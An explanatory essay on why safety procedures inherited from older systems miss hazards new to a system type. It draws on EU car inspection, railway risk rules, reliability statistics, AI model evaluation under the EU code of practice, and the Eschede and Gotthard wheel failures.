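# How inherited safety procedures miss hazards new to a type of system

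## What safety procedures are and how a new system inherits them

A safety procedure is a prescribed inspection, test, analysis, maintenance task or approval step meant to prevent harm. Makers and regulators of a new machine or AI model usually reuse an existing procedure, and most of it fits. For example, a garage might inspect an electric car using its checklist for petrol cars. The mechanic checks the brakes, tyres and lights, and crosses out the line about the exhaust. The checklist has no line for the high-voltage battery, so the car passes without a battery check.

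European vehicle testing has had a gap of roughly this kind. An EU directive of 2014 sets the minimum content of the periodic test that almost every registered car must take. In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission noted that electric and hybrid cars had been on the road for many years without common rules for testing their high-voltage systems. The invented garage simplifies the real situation, because member states had meanwhile developed their own differing test protocols. The Commission proposed new test items for high-voltage systems and training for the inspectors who would use them.

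Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026). Fully electric cars would get a separate test section for high-voltage components, as Berliner Zeitung reported in *Kein jährlicher Tüv für ältere Autos*. The Council and Parliament still have to adopt the text, and countries then have three years to write it into national law, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections*. The common battery check may therefore arrive in the slower countries around 2030, some sixteen years after the directive that the agreement amends.

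### Hazards and failures

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. Damaged insulation on a high-voltage cable is a hazard even if no one touches the cable. A failure mode is the way a part or function fails, such as cracking, overheating or giving a wrong output. Many hazards come from failures, but some do not. An electric car at walking pace can be so quiet that a pedestrian steps out in front of it, even though nothing in the car has failed.

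Engineers classify failures by cause, usually with definitions from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. A random failure happens at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation. Lundteigen and Rausand add in *Failures and Failure Classification* that the failure rate may be roughly constant during a part's useful life but varies during early burn-in and wear-out. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance that a part survives to time t is e^(−λt). Someone who has observed enough identical parts can estimate λ, notice when wear-out begins, and set an inspection interval to match.

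A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or production, and recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. According to *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, it can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or similar factors, so replacing a part with an identical one would not remove it. A technical note reproduced in *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, distinguishes systematic failures from random ones by their probability, which is 1 for a systematic failure once its triggering conditions are met.

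When a failure occurs every time certain conditions arise, its rate depends on how people use the system as well as on how its makers built it. Software failures are of this kind, since software does not wear out. This dependence on use is a problem for anyone reusing a safety procedure, because a failure that almost never occurred can occur several times a day when an unchanged design is put to a new use.

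The boundary between random and systematic failures is not always clear. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, called the IEC definitions "more than a little mystifying" and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in a computer's memory. The event is random, but it is hard to say that the hardware has degraded. Such borderline cases do not affect the clear ones, such as a worn bearing (random) or a wrong line of code (systematic).

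A system type is a group of systems that share the design features relevant to how they fail, such as one wheel design or one kind of AI model. A type-specific hazard arises from features of one system type and was absent or negligible in the systems the procedure originally covered. Electric shock from the battery, for example, is a negligible hazard in most petrol cars because their batteries are usually only twelve volts. A checklist for petrol cars might well include a line for clean battery terminals, and a mechanic in a hurry could tick it for an electric car and believe he had checked the battery.

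### Three routes of inheritance

An inherited procedure is one written for an earlier system or a general class of systems and now applied to a new one. It can reach the new system through a general standard, the predecessor's own paperwork, or approval by comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) governs how companies assess the risk of significant changes to a railway. It is a useful example of how these routes work because it specifies what a company may skip when it inherits a procedure.

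A general standard is a set of rules for a whole class of systems, like the EU's list of test items for cars. The railway term is "code of practice", a written set of rules that can control one or more specific hazards if applied correctly. The code must be widely recognised in the railway sector, or the company must justify it to an independent assessor. It must also be relevant to the hazards in question, and successful use in similar cases is enough to show this.

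A procedure inherited from a predecessor is the last model's maintenance manual, test plan or list of hazards, edited for the next model. Firms do much of this editing internally, before a regulator sees any document. The railway rules also let a company derive the safety requirements for a new system from the safety analyses or safety records of an older one.

In approval by comparison, the applicant makes a no-worse-than claim, that is, a claim that the new system is at least as safe as an existing one. Railway law calls the existing one a "reference system" and sets four conditions for it:

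- It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today.
- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- It runs under similar operating conditions.
- It runs in a similar environment.

Where the new system deviates from the old, the company must show that it still reaches at least the same level of safety.

A company can also estimate the risk afresh instead of inheriting procedures, by working out how often each hazard would cause an accident and how bad the accident would be. The company chooses the method, and the assessor may not impose one. Inheriting is much less work, because a company that relies on a code of practice or a reference system may limit its search for hazards to confirming that the code or system is relevant and identifying deviations from it. Risks that a suitable code covers "need not be analysed further". Once the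 paperwork is complete, the national safety authority may ask for additional checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

The European Commission still requires a competent team to identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard of the whole system, and any hazard that the code or reference system does not cover needs its own risk estimate. But the result depends heavily on the list of deviations, and a less obvious deviation gets onto that list only if someone already suspects that it matters. A team comparing an electric car with a petrol car would list the battery but might leave out the tyres, since both cars have four, even though the electric car is often heavier and loads them differently.

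### Why people inherit procedures

The main argument for inheritance is that old procedures preserve knowledge that would otherwise be forgotten. Many items on a mature checklist were added after something broke and hurt someone. They still guard against those hazards after the engineers who added them have retired and the accident reports have been archived. A team that writes its procedures from scratch has to identify the same hazards on its own or learn of them from another accident.

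Inheriting procedures also reduces the testing a new system needs, which can make it safer. If a new train shares forty hazards with the old one and adds three, a team that accepts the established controls for the forty can concentrate on the three. Common procedures can also replace conflicting national practices, which the European Commission gave as one reason to write a common high-voltage test.

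There is little direct evidence that inheritance works. In the preamble to *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), the forerunner of the railway rules above, the European Commission stated that codes of practice, comparison and explicit estimation had all "been used successfully" in railway applications. It gave no figures there, and it was justifying its own law. The Commission also credits vehicle approval rules and regular inspections for the small percentage of EU road crashes caused by defects. That is plausible, but without a comparable region that has no inspections, it is hard to tell how much they contribute. The case for inheritance rests more on the reasoning in the last two paragraphs than on measurement. It is strongest for the hazards that old and new systems share, and an older system's record is only weak evidence that a new one is safe.

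### Five ways to miss a hazard

An inherited procedure can miss a hazard at several points. The list below is meant to help sort cases, but it is not an established taxonomy, and one accident can fit several categories. The examples come from EU vehicle testing, where the Commission has described weaknesses in its own procedure.

1. No check exists. High-voltage systems are one example. Automatic emergency braking is another: it has been compulsory on new types of car since 2022, and ETSC (2025), the European Transport Safety Council, saw an "immediate need" for examiners to test it and other new electronic systems.

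2. A check exists but cannot detect the fault. The Commission found some exhaust tests "no longer sensitive enough" to pick up emission failures in modern vehicles. The inspector does everything correctly and the instrument shows nothing wrong. This is arguably worse than having no check, because the owner leaves with a certificate.

3. The check comes too late or too rarely. In most member states a car has its first test four years after registration, and in many the later tests are two years apart. A fault that develops in month three has a long time to do harm. The Commission wanted yearly tests for cars and vans more than ten years old, but the negotiators kept the two-year minimum, as Berliner Zeitung reported.

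4. Someone finds the fault and rates it too mild. The grade decides what happens next, since a vehicle with a dangerous deficiency can lose its right to use the road. The Commission proposed that inspectors should treat tampering with any component as a major or dangerous deficiency. Railway companies make a similar judgement earlier on, when they may class a hazard as "broadly acceptable" and analyse it no further, provided they record their reasons.

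5. A known warning does not reach those who need it. Existing law was supposed to supply test centres with the technical data they need, and the Commission concluded that it had proved ineffective. Recalls raise the same difficulty. A manufacturer may have announced a defect publicly, yet under the 2026 deal countries may check at inspection whether the owner has had the repair done, and need not. In railways, a company that learns that a safety measure is inadequate must alert users of other systems that rely on the same measure, but only as far as it knows of them.

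The steps are listed roughly in the order in which they have to succeed. For a fault that an inspection ought to catch, the chance of preventing harm is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where each p is the chance that one step works given that the earlier ones did. If every p is 0.9, the product is about 0.59, so the procedure still fails to prevent harm from about four faults in ten. For a hazard specific to one type of system, p₁ may be close to zero, and then the product is also close to zero, however well the later steps are done.

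### How developers train, test and release an AI model

An AI model of the kind widely used today is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the weights after each error. They then train it on worked examples and scored tasks so that it follows instructions, solves problems and refuses some harmful requests. Because nobody writes its behaviour line by line, developers must discover much of what it does by testing it.

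Those tests are called evaluations. A developer gives the model a set of questions or tasks, usually before release, and scores the results for ability, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer, and for behaviour, such as whether it deceives its user. If the results are acceptable, perhaps after more training or added filters, the developer releases the model through an app or a paid connection for other companies' software. The release sometimes starts with a small group, and the developer then monitors how people use the model.

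A chatbot replies to a person, who decides what to do about the reply. An AI agent carries out a task over several steps by using tools. For example, it might search the web, run a program, read the result and choose its next action. A long-running model is built to work like this for hours or days without supervision at each step. The same weights can serve as a chatbot or an agent. As with the missing battery check, an evaluation that scores single answers does not check for a harmful sequence of actions, each of which might look harmless alone.

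All three routes of inheritance exist in AI. A developer can follow a general standard, rerun the evaluations it wrote for its last model, or argue by comparison. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that have the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, allows the third. A developer may treat an existing model as a "safe reference model" for a given risk and count a new one as "similarly safe or safer". It then does not have to publish a summary of its report on the new model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (names of Anthropic models) together, shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the others.

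The conditions for a reference model are looser in one respect than those for a railway. The developer must know the model well, including its design and safeguards, but the model doesn't need to have gone through the Code's full risk assessment if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. A chain of comparisons can therefore begin with a model that nobody assessed under the Code.

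The Code is more exacting about the difference between chatbots and agents. It lists access to tools and the degree of autonomy among the possible sources of risk. It also treats a model with different tools as a different version, and specifies that a comparison between models concerns a single version of each. On that reading, a developer that gives an approved chatbot a web browser and a command line would have a new version to compare, even though the model's weights have not changed.

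## How much an older system's safety record proves about a new one

A claim that a new system is no worse than an older one usually draws on how long the older system ran and which failures people saw. Some of that evidence may apply to the new system, but it is limited even as evidence about the older one, especially when failures are supposed to be very rare.

### What a run without failures shows

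Suppose a train's emergency brake fails with probability p each time a driver uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

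If a brake makes 1,000 stops without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.003 per stop, or one failure in 333 stops. The brake's actual rate may be far lower, but a brake with a rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 stops. For a system that runs continuously at a constant failure rate, the bound after t hours without a failure is about 3/t failures per hour.

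The bound can also apply to software, even though software failures are systematic. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) explains that the randomness comes from the unpredictable series of inputs the program receives.

Passing more tests adds less evidence of safety if the tests are not independent. Testers who run the same easy test a thousand times learn little more than they did from the first run. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this by letting the result of one test affect the next. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first, so a program with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, whether there are ten or ten million. The paper also considers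 an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that results cluster in this way. The assessor's worst-case confidence in the program rises at first as it passes more tests, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures begins to look like a sign that the tests are unrepresentative.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Civil airliners are often required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). By the 3/t rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

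The requirement of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system which just meets it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies about 100 million hours of flying. Even if the fleet flew all those hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times too high to show that the design met the requirement.

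Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated the average wait for the first failure of a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the wait is over a million years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Testers can also fix each fault as they find it, but this has diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold as total running time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

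Confidence in a very low failure rate has to come mostly from sources other than testing. Littlewood and Strigini show how much using Bayesian inference, a method for updating beliefs on evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. The observer can expect a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing only if they already expected roughly a million before the test.

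One possible reason to trust a new system is a good record with earlier products. If all n products of a development method have succeeded, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes out of nine, that chance is 10/11, or about 91%. This is respectable for a method of writing software, but far too low for an airliner's flight controls. The formula also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones.

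Some regulators have responded by relying less on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a lower risk must add separate protection.

### Adding an old record to a new one

When a new system replaces an old one, an assessor may have a long record for the old system, a short one for the new, and some reason to think the new one is no worse. US regulators rely on a similar comparison when they clear a medical device as "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. Bayesian inference can combine the two records with the reason for thinking the new system is no worse. The assessor gives each possible failure probability a weight, called a prior, multiplies it by the chance that a system with that failure probability would have produced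 the observed record, and rescales the results so they add up to one.

Few people can defend a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements from the assessor, such as "I am 80% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000". It then finds the lowest confidence in the claim given by any prior that fits those statements. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the result is cautious only relative to the statements, the statistical model and the claim. The calculation does not justify the assessor's initial 80% confidence.

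In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that using beliefs about the old system as the prior for a better one gives optimistic predictions, even if the new software is certainly more reliable.

In an invented example, engineers think an old program is equally likely to fail once in 100,000 uses or once in ten. They replace it with an improved program that is equally likely to fail once in 100,000 uses or once in 1,000, and it passes 100 tests. An assessor who still uses the old prior reasons that a program failing once in ten uses would almost never pass them all (0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003), and becomes more than 99.99% confident that the new program fails only once in 100,000 uses. But a program that fails once in 1,000 uses would also pass all 100 tests about 90% of the time, so the correct confidence is only about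 52%.

### A worked case with a self-driving car

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car that has driven through a city's autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Only the environment changes. The paper leaves software updates and other changes to the car for future work, so its numbers do not directly apply to a new type of system.

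The unit of evidence is a scenario, a short sequence of events on the road that the car either handles or fails to handle. The assessor makes three statements:

- With 80% confidence, the failure probability per scenario in the old season is at most 1 in 10,000.
- With 80% confidence, the same is true in the new season.
- With 90% confidence, the new season's failure probability is no higher than the old season's.

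The paper supports the last of these, the no-worse-than claim, by supposing that adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in the old season and 9% in the new one. The 90% figure is a judgement based on those shares, and the paper gives no formula for it.

With 200 failure-free scenarios from the new season and no scenarios from the old one, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a worst-case confidence of 0.844 that the failure probability in the new season is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises that confidence to about 0.899. They estimate that the 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones in this example, or roughly one new scenario for every eight old ones.

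Collecting more old evidence eventually stops helping. The assessor left a 10% chance that results are worse in summer than in winter. If they are, the system could have a perfect winter record and still do poorly in summer, so another million winter scenarios would not remove that possibility.

The published figures also seem too high for a true worst case. The paper omits the proof, and it is possible to find priors that fit all three statements and give lower numbers. For example, put 80% on a new failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 20% on one just above 1 in 1,000. Cars with those failure probabilities would pass 200 scenarios with chances of 0.980 and 0.819, so the confidence is:

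(0.8 × 0.980) / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) ≈ 0.827

With the 1,000 old scenarios included, another permitted prior gives a confidence of 0.847 instead of 0.899. This prior puts 70% on both probabilities being 1 in 10,000, 10% on both being just above 1 in 1,000, 10% on an old probability of 1 and a new one of 1 in 10,000, and 10% on an old probability of 0 and a new one just above 1 in 1,000. By this check, the old evidence raises the worst-case confidence by no more than about 0.02, compared with about 0.055 in the paper.

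### A new hazard can make the claim false

A claim that a new system is no more dangerous than an older one can be wrong because the new type has a hazard nobody foresaw. Suppose a bus company replaces diesel buses, which have a dangerous failure on 1 trip in 10,000, with battery buses. The battery buses have better brakes and doors, which halve the risk from the hazards the two types share, to 0.5 in 10,000. But the battery adds a risk of 2 in 10,000 that the company didn't think to compare, so the total is about 2.5 in 10,000, or two and a half times the risk of the diesel buses.

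The diesel buses' record, however long, cannot show how often batteries fail dangerously. If a dangerous battery failure occurs on 0.0002 of trips, the company would need about 3/0.0002 = 15,000 trips with battery buses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe a way to measure how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. Let P(e | c) be the chance of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | not c) the chance of seeing it if c is false. The measure is:

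[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The paper's own example is a tool for judging test results that engineers had checked against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, the tool might have done equally well on the old version whether or not it judges the new one correctly. The measure of how strongly the earlier check supports using the tool on the new version is then zero, and the paper concludes that the check has no value as evidence.

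The bus case works out the same way. The claim here is that the battery adds no dangerous failures. A clean safety record for diesel buses is equally likely whether that claim is true or false, so the measure is zero for that claim. The record may still be good evidence about the doors.

An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference can allow for a new hazard by lowering the 90% confidence in the no-worse-than statement, but one who doesn't suspect the hazard has no particular reason to. Comparing the shares of adverse scenarios doesn't help either, because someone first has to decide which scenarios count as adverse.

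### Estimating the kinds of incident nobody has seen

A record does contain some information about what is missing from it. If many kinds of incident have occurred only once, there are probably others that have not occurred yet. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of an unseen kind is:

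number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of incidents

Suppose the bus company has recorded 200 incidents with its diesel buses, and 12 kinds of incident appear only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet in the files is 12/200, or 6%.

To see why this works, let pᵢ be the probability that an incident is of kind i. The chance that kind i is missing from N incidents and then occurs in the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The chance that it occurs exactly once in N incidents is Npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by N gives almost the same value as the first, and summing over all kinds gives the estimate.

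The derivation also shows why the estimate leaves out hazards that only the new type has. A battery fire of the new kind has pᵢ = 0 on a diesel bus, so it adds nothing to either sum. Such fires and other battery faults might make up 20% of incidents on the new buses, with the rest following the old pattern. The true chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind would then be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06, or about 25%, but the estimate from the diesel record would still be 6%.

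Another weakness is that the estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents, since splitting "door fault" into nine categories will create more kinds that occurred only once. It also gives only a share of incidents, not how often they happen or how many people they hurt. The estimate is more useful once the new buses have their own record, when a high value would be a reason to keep looking.

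### When a product counts as proven in use

Engineers call the formal version of "it has worked so far" a proven-in-use argument. They use it when they want to put an existing product into a safety role or an environment for which its makers did not develop it. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, set out what such an argument needs:

- The past environment must be typical of the intended use and must expose the product to a representative, random mix of conditions.
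- The units that people compare must be similar. If the maker fixes a bug, the result usually counts as a different product.
- Users must be able to observe every failure and must record it.
- They must also record how long each unit was in use, including when it was out of service or retired.

Schäbe and Braband derive these requirements from a result in probability theory. If each fault is rare, the faults are independent, and outside conditions trigger them at random in a pattern that stays steady over time, then the combined failures occur at a roughly constant rate. An assessor can divide failures by operating hours and expect the result to hold next year only if the rate is roughly constant.

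The number of hours still matters. The IEC 61508 standard grades safety functions from level 1, the lowest, to level 4, and even level 1 requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. This figure comes from applying the 3/t rule to a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Schäbe and Braband applied the requirement to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They assumed that it had safely treated about 50,000 patients before the first incident and counted each treatment as an hour. Even with these generous assumptions, the machine had only a sixth of the hours required for level 1.

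One objection is that the requirements are too strict for software that is still being maintained. If a manufacturer must start counting operating hours from zero after every bug fix, it has a reason to leave known faults unfixed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise this kind of all-or-nothing treatment, and giving partial credit for the old hours seems fairer. But partial credit requires a justified belief that the fix made nothing worse, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that high confidence in this seems to require running the fixed version for a long time.

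A more serious problem is deciding what counts as "similar". Littlewood and Strigini asked whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to software that carries a pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and found no accepted measure of similarity that could answer the question. As with the railway list of deviations, a product can meet every requirement on paper when nobody has thought to compare the feature that matters.

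### Long service and slow change in aviation

Airliners have proved extremely reliable in service, yet by the calculations above, no feasible amount of testing could have shown this in advance. In *Rational Accidents*, John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, argues that they became this reliable because large fleets of similar aircraft flew for decades, investigators studied the crashes, and manufacturers changed their designs slowly enough for the lessons to apply to the next model. He argues that tests and calculations alone could not have produced this reliability or justified confidence in it, because experts always have to judge how well a test represents real flight. He mainly contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are far fewer and have given their operators much less experience to learn from.

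Littlewood and Strigini had described a similar process as "stepwise improvement". Designers replace the parts that proved weakest, test the replacements separately, and leave each generation in service long enough to build up a convincing record. They thought this could in principle lead from ordinary reliability to very high reliability.

They also gave reasons to doubt it. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another part not designed to carry it. In some large software systems, reliability levels off after many fixes, and the next fix is then as likely to do harm as good. A change that looks small on a drawing can therefore have large effects, and slow change helps only if designers keep the interactions between parts simple enough to understand.

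Aircraft manufacturers have also made large changes, moving from propellers to jets, from cables to electronic flight controls, and from aluminium to composite materials. A defender of Downer can reply that many such technologies came to airliners only after years of military use. The F-16 fighter, for example, flew with electronic controls more than a decade before the Airbus A320. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on experience from a different environment, which Schäbe and Braband warn against in their first requirement.

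The effect of slow design change on safety is also hard to separate from the effects of better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance over the same decades. There is no second aviation industry for comparison that changed its designs quickly and kept everything else the same. Downer's explanation fits the limits of testing well, but the history of one industry cannot show how much of the improvement came from slow change.

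If he is broadly right, aviation's record is a poor precedent for industries that change their designs quickly. For instance, we could infer that an updated AI model is safe because its predecessor was only if the record was long and the change was small. Even in aviation, the record provides the least evidence about the new features of the latest aircraft, because earlier fleets flew without them.

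## Accident investigations of train wheels and aircraft engine mounts

The calculations above show that an old safety record can prove little about a new feature. Accident investigations can show how inspectors miss a fault in such a feature. The three accidents below, two on railways and one in aviation, all involved metal fatigue. A load too small to break a part at once can start a crack if it is repeated often enough, and each further repetition can lengthen the crack slightly until the part snaps.

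When a crack grows slowly, inspectors have time to find it before the part breaks. Suppose a crack is large enough to find for the last L kilometres before the break, and inspectors check the part every I kilometres. If the crack can start at any time, the chance that at least one inspection falls within those L kilometres is L/I, or 1 if L is longer than I. The chance of finding the crack is lower, because an inspector can miss it. An inherited procedure can fail because cracks grow faster in the new use, because the interval is too long, or because the inspectors examine the wrong surface.

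### Eschede, 1998: a tram wheel on a high-speed train

On 3 June 1998 a German ICE train was running from Munich to Hamburg at 200 km/h when the steel tyre of one wheel broke. The tyre lodged in the carriage floor and then hit a set of points near Eschede, which lifted the axle off the rails. Part of the train struck the supports of a road bridge, and the bridge collapsed onto the carriages passing under it. The accident killed 101 people, according to Nakao's case summary, *InterCity Express Accident*.

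The first ICE trains had solid steel wheels, which made the carriages vibrate at cruising speed, so engineers replaced them with wheels containing rubber. Richard, Sander and colleagues explain in *Numerical and Experimental Investigations on Fatigue Crack Growth in a Wheel* that trams and underground trains had used such wheels for decades to reduce wear and noise. The ICE version had a steel tyre around an inner rim, with 34 rubber blocks squeezed between the two. It received its permit for high-speed trains in autumn 1992.

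A tyre that rests on rubber bends a little where it meets the rail, which stretches the metal on its inner surface. Richard and colleagues modelled a tyre with a diameter of 862 mm, the size of the one that broke. A new wheel measured 920 mm and the rules allowed wear down to 854 mm, so the broken tyre was worn thin but still within the limit. At the worst point on the modelled tyre's inner surface, the stress varied between 6 and 220 megapascals with each turn of the wheel. This range grows as the tyre wears, according to lecture slides by Gietzelt (2021), *Why everything get broken*.

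The crack started on the inner surface, next to the rubber, and had spread through about 80% of the tyre's cross-section before the tyre broke. To find out how long this took, Richard and colleagues applied the tyre's probable load history to samples of the same steel and compared the marks on the broken surfaces. Thirty millimetres of growth took more than 35 million turns of the wheel, or over 95,000 km. Gietzelt gives the tyre's total distance as 1.8 million km, so the crack was growing for at least the last twentieth of the tyre's life.

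There is much less published evidence about what the inspections could detect. Richard and colleagues do not discuss inspection. Nakao, relying on the magazine Der Spiegel, writes that a Munich workshop had checked the train the night before, using an acoustic sensor to measure the wheels' diameter and thickness. One wheel on the derailed carriage was out by 1.1 mm, against a limit of 0.6 mm. The staff left it in place because they assumed the deviation affected only passenger comfort. Nakao does not identify this wheel as the one that broke or show that a crack caused the deviation.

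If the account is right, the workshop was checking the shape of the wheels. A cracked tyre might wear unevenly and so fail a shape check, but this would be an indirect sign at best. To find the crack itself, inspectors would have had to take the wheel apart or use an instrument that detects flaws inside the steel, such as an ultrasonic probe.

Even a suitable instrument has to be used often enough. *New systems for testing wheels and wheel sets* (Rockstroh, Kappes and Walte, 2006) describes a later system that inspected ICE wheels from below, without removing them, every 240,000 km. If a crack was detectable for 95,000 km, the chance of an inspection falling within that distance would be only about 40% (95/240). This is not an estimate for Eschede, because the railway had replaced the rubber-sprung wheels by then and the 95,000 km is a minimum. But it shows that inspections that seem frequent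 can still miss a slow-growing crack.

People disputed whether anyone could have foreseen the accident. DW reported that the defence at the criminal trial relied on more than 1,000 pages of reports by experts from Switzerland, Sweden, South Africa and Japan, who thought nobody could have. Richard and colleagues partly agree. Most experts had judged the tyre strong enough even when worn, and the paper concludes that nobody could have predicted the fracture. That conclusion is mainly about why the crack started. The crack then grew for at least 95,000 km, and an inspector with the right instrument could have found it during that time, even if nobody had predicted it.

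Nakao is more critical and says that nobody had tested the design, or used it in service, at high speed. But in his summary he also describes the wheel as suitable for up to 284 km/h, so his claim about testing needs some caution. In any case, the tram record was weak evidence because it came from much slower vehicles and could not show how a tyre would last at 200 km/h.

Before the Eschede accident, inspectors probably either had no check for cracks on the inner surface or used one that could not detect them. If Der Spiegel's account is right and the crack did cause the deviation, the staff also found a sign of the fault but underestimated its seriousness.

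### The Gotthard Base Tunnel, 2023: a warning about other wheels

On 10 August 2023 a train driver in Switzerland saw smoke coming from a wagon of an oncoming northbound freight train. An inspector at Bellinzona switched off the brakes on the freight train's fourteenth wagon, and the train went on after a successful brake test. About 10 km into the Gotthard Base Tunnel, a piece broke off a wheel on the eleventh wagon. The train ran on for about 7 km with a derailed axle hanging under it, until the axle wrecked a set of points and many of the wagons behind derailed. No one was hurt, but the damage came to about 150 million Swiss francs, and the tunnel did not fully reopen until September 2024.

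The broken wheel was a type BA 390. European railways already had special rules for a very similar wheel. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) runs a system in which regulators and companies form a task force after an accident to agree on safety measures. One task force had dealt with broken freight wheels between 2017 and 2019. It covered the BA 004, which cracked in the rim, and the BA 314, which cracked in the web, the plate that connects the rim to the hub.

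ERA's *JNS NP TF "Broken wheels"* (2022) sets out the task force's results. The task force no longer counted the BA 004 as "thermostable", meaning able to withstand severe heat from braking, and had set a minimum diameter of 880 mm for both types. The Gotthard wheel measured 862 mm after its last reprofiling (by coincidence the same as the Eschede tyre). This was 18 mm below the limit, but the limit did not cover BA 390 wheels like this one.

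This resembles a case in which a known warning does not reach the people who need it. The owners of BA 390 wheels could read the warning, but it was about other wheels. The task force kept the scope narrow because, until 2019, it knew of cracks starting in the rim only on BA 004 wheels. Extending the measures to BA 390 wheels would have meant acting on their similar shape alone.

### How composite brake blocks heat a wheel

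Freight wagons usually brake by pressing blocks against the wheel's running surface, called the tread. Cast-iron blocks roughen the tread and make trains noisy, so owners have switched to composite blocks to meet noise rules. About 500,000 wagons across Europe now have them, according to heise online's *After train accident*.

Braking turns the train's motion into heat, which the brake block and the wheel absorb. Most composite blocks conduct heat less well than iron ones, so the wheel takes more of it. A Swedish study from 2021 found higher thermal stress in wheels with composite blocks, with hot spots that barely moved around the rim. SUST's *Abschlussbericht über die Entgleisung eines Güterzuges im Gotthard-Basistunnel*, the final report of the Swiss accident investigation board, relies partly on this study. Train speeds have also risen, from about 60 km/h to as much as 100 km/h, according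 to heise online. The energy that brakes must absorb rises with the square of the speed, so a stop from 100 km/h produces nearly three times as much heat per tonne as one from 60 km/h.

A train wheel that has overheated can look normal after it cools and still be at risk of cracking. The rim of a new wheel is under compression, which holds small cracks closed. If a brake sticks, the rim heats up, but the cooler web keeps it from expanding freely, so the hot steel deforms permanently. When the rim cools and shrinks, this deformation leaves it under tension. Small cracks can then open and grow as the wheel turns.

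SUST concluded in June 2025 that this kind of overheating had caused fatigue cracks in the tread of the BA 390 wheel. The cracks grew slowly into the web until the wheel broke, but the investigators could not establish how long this took. In a press release, SUST (2025) called the crack pattern on the train's wheels a systematic phenomenon.

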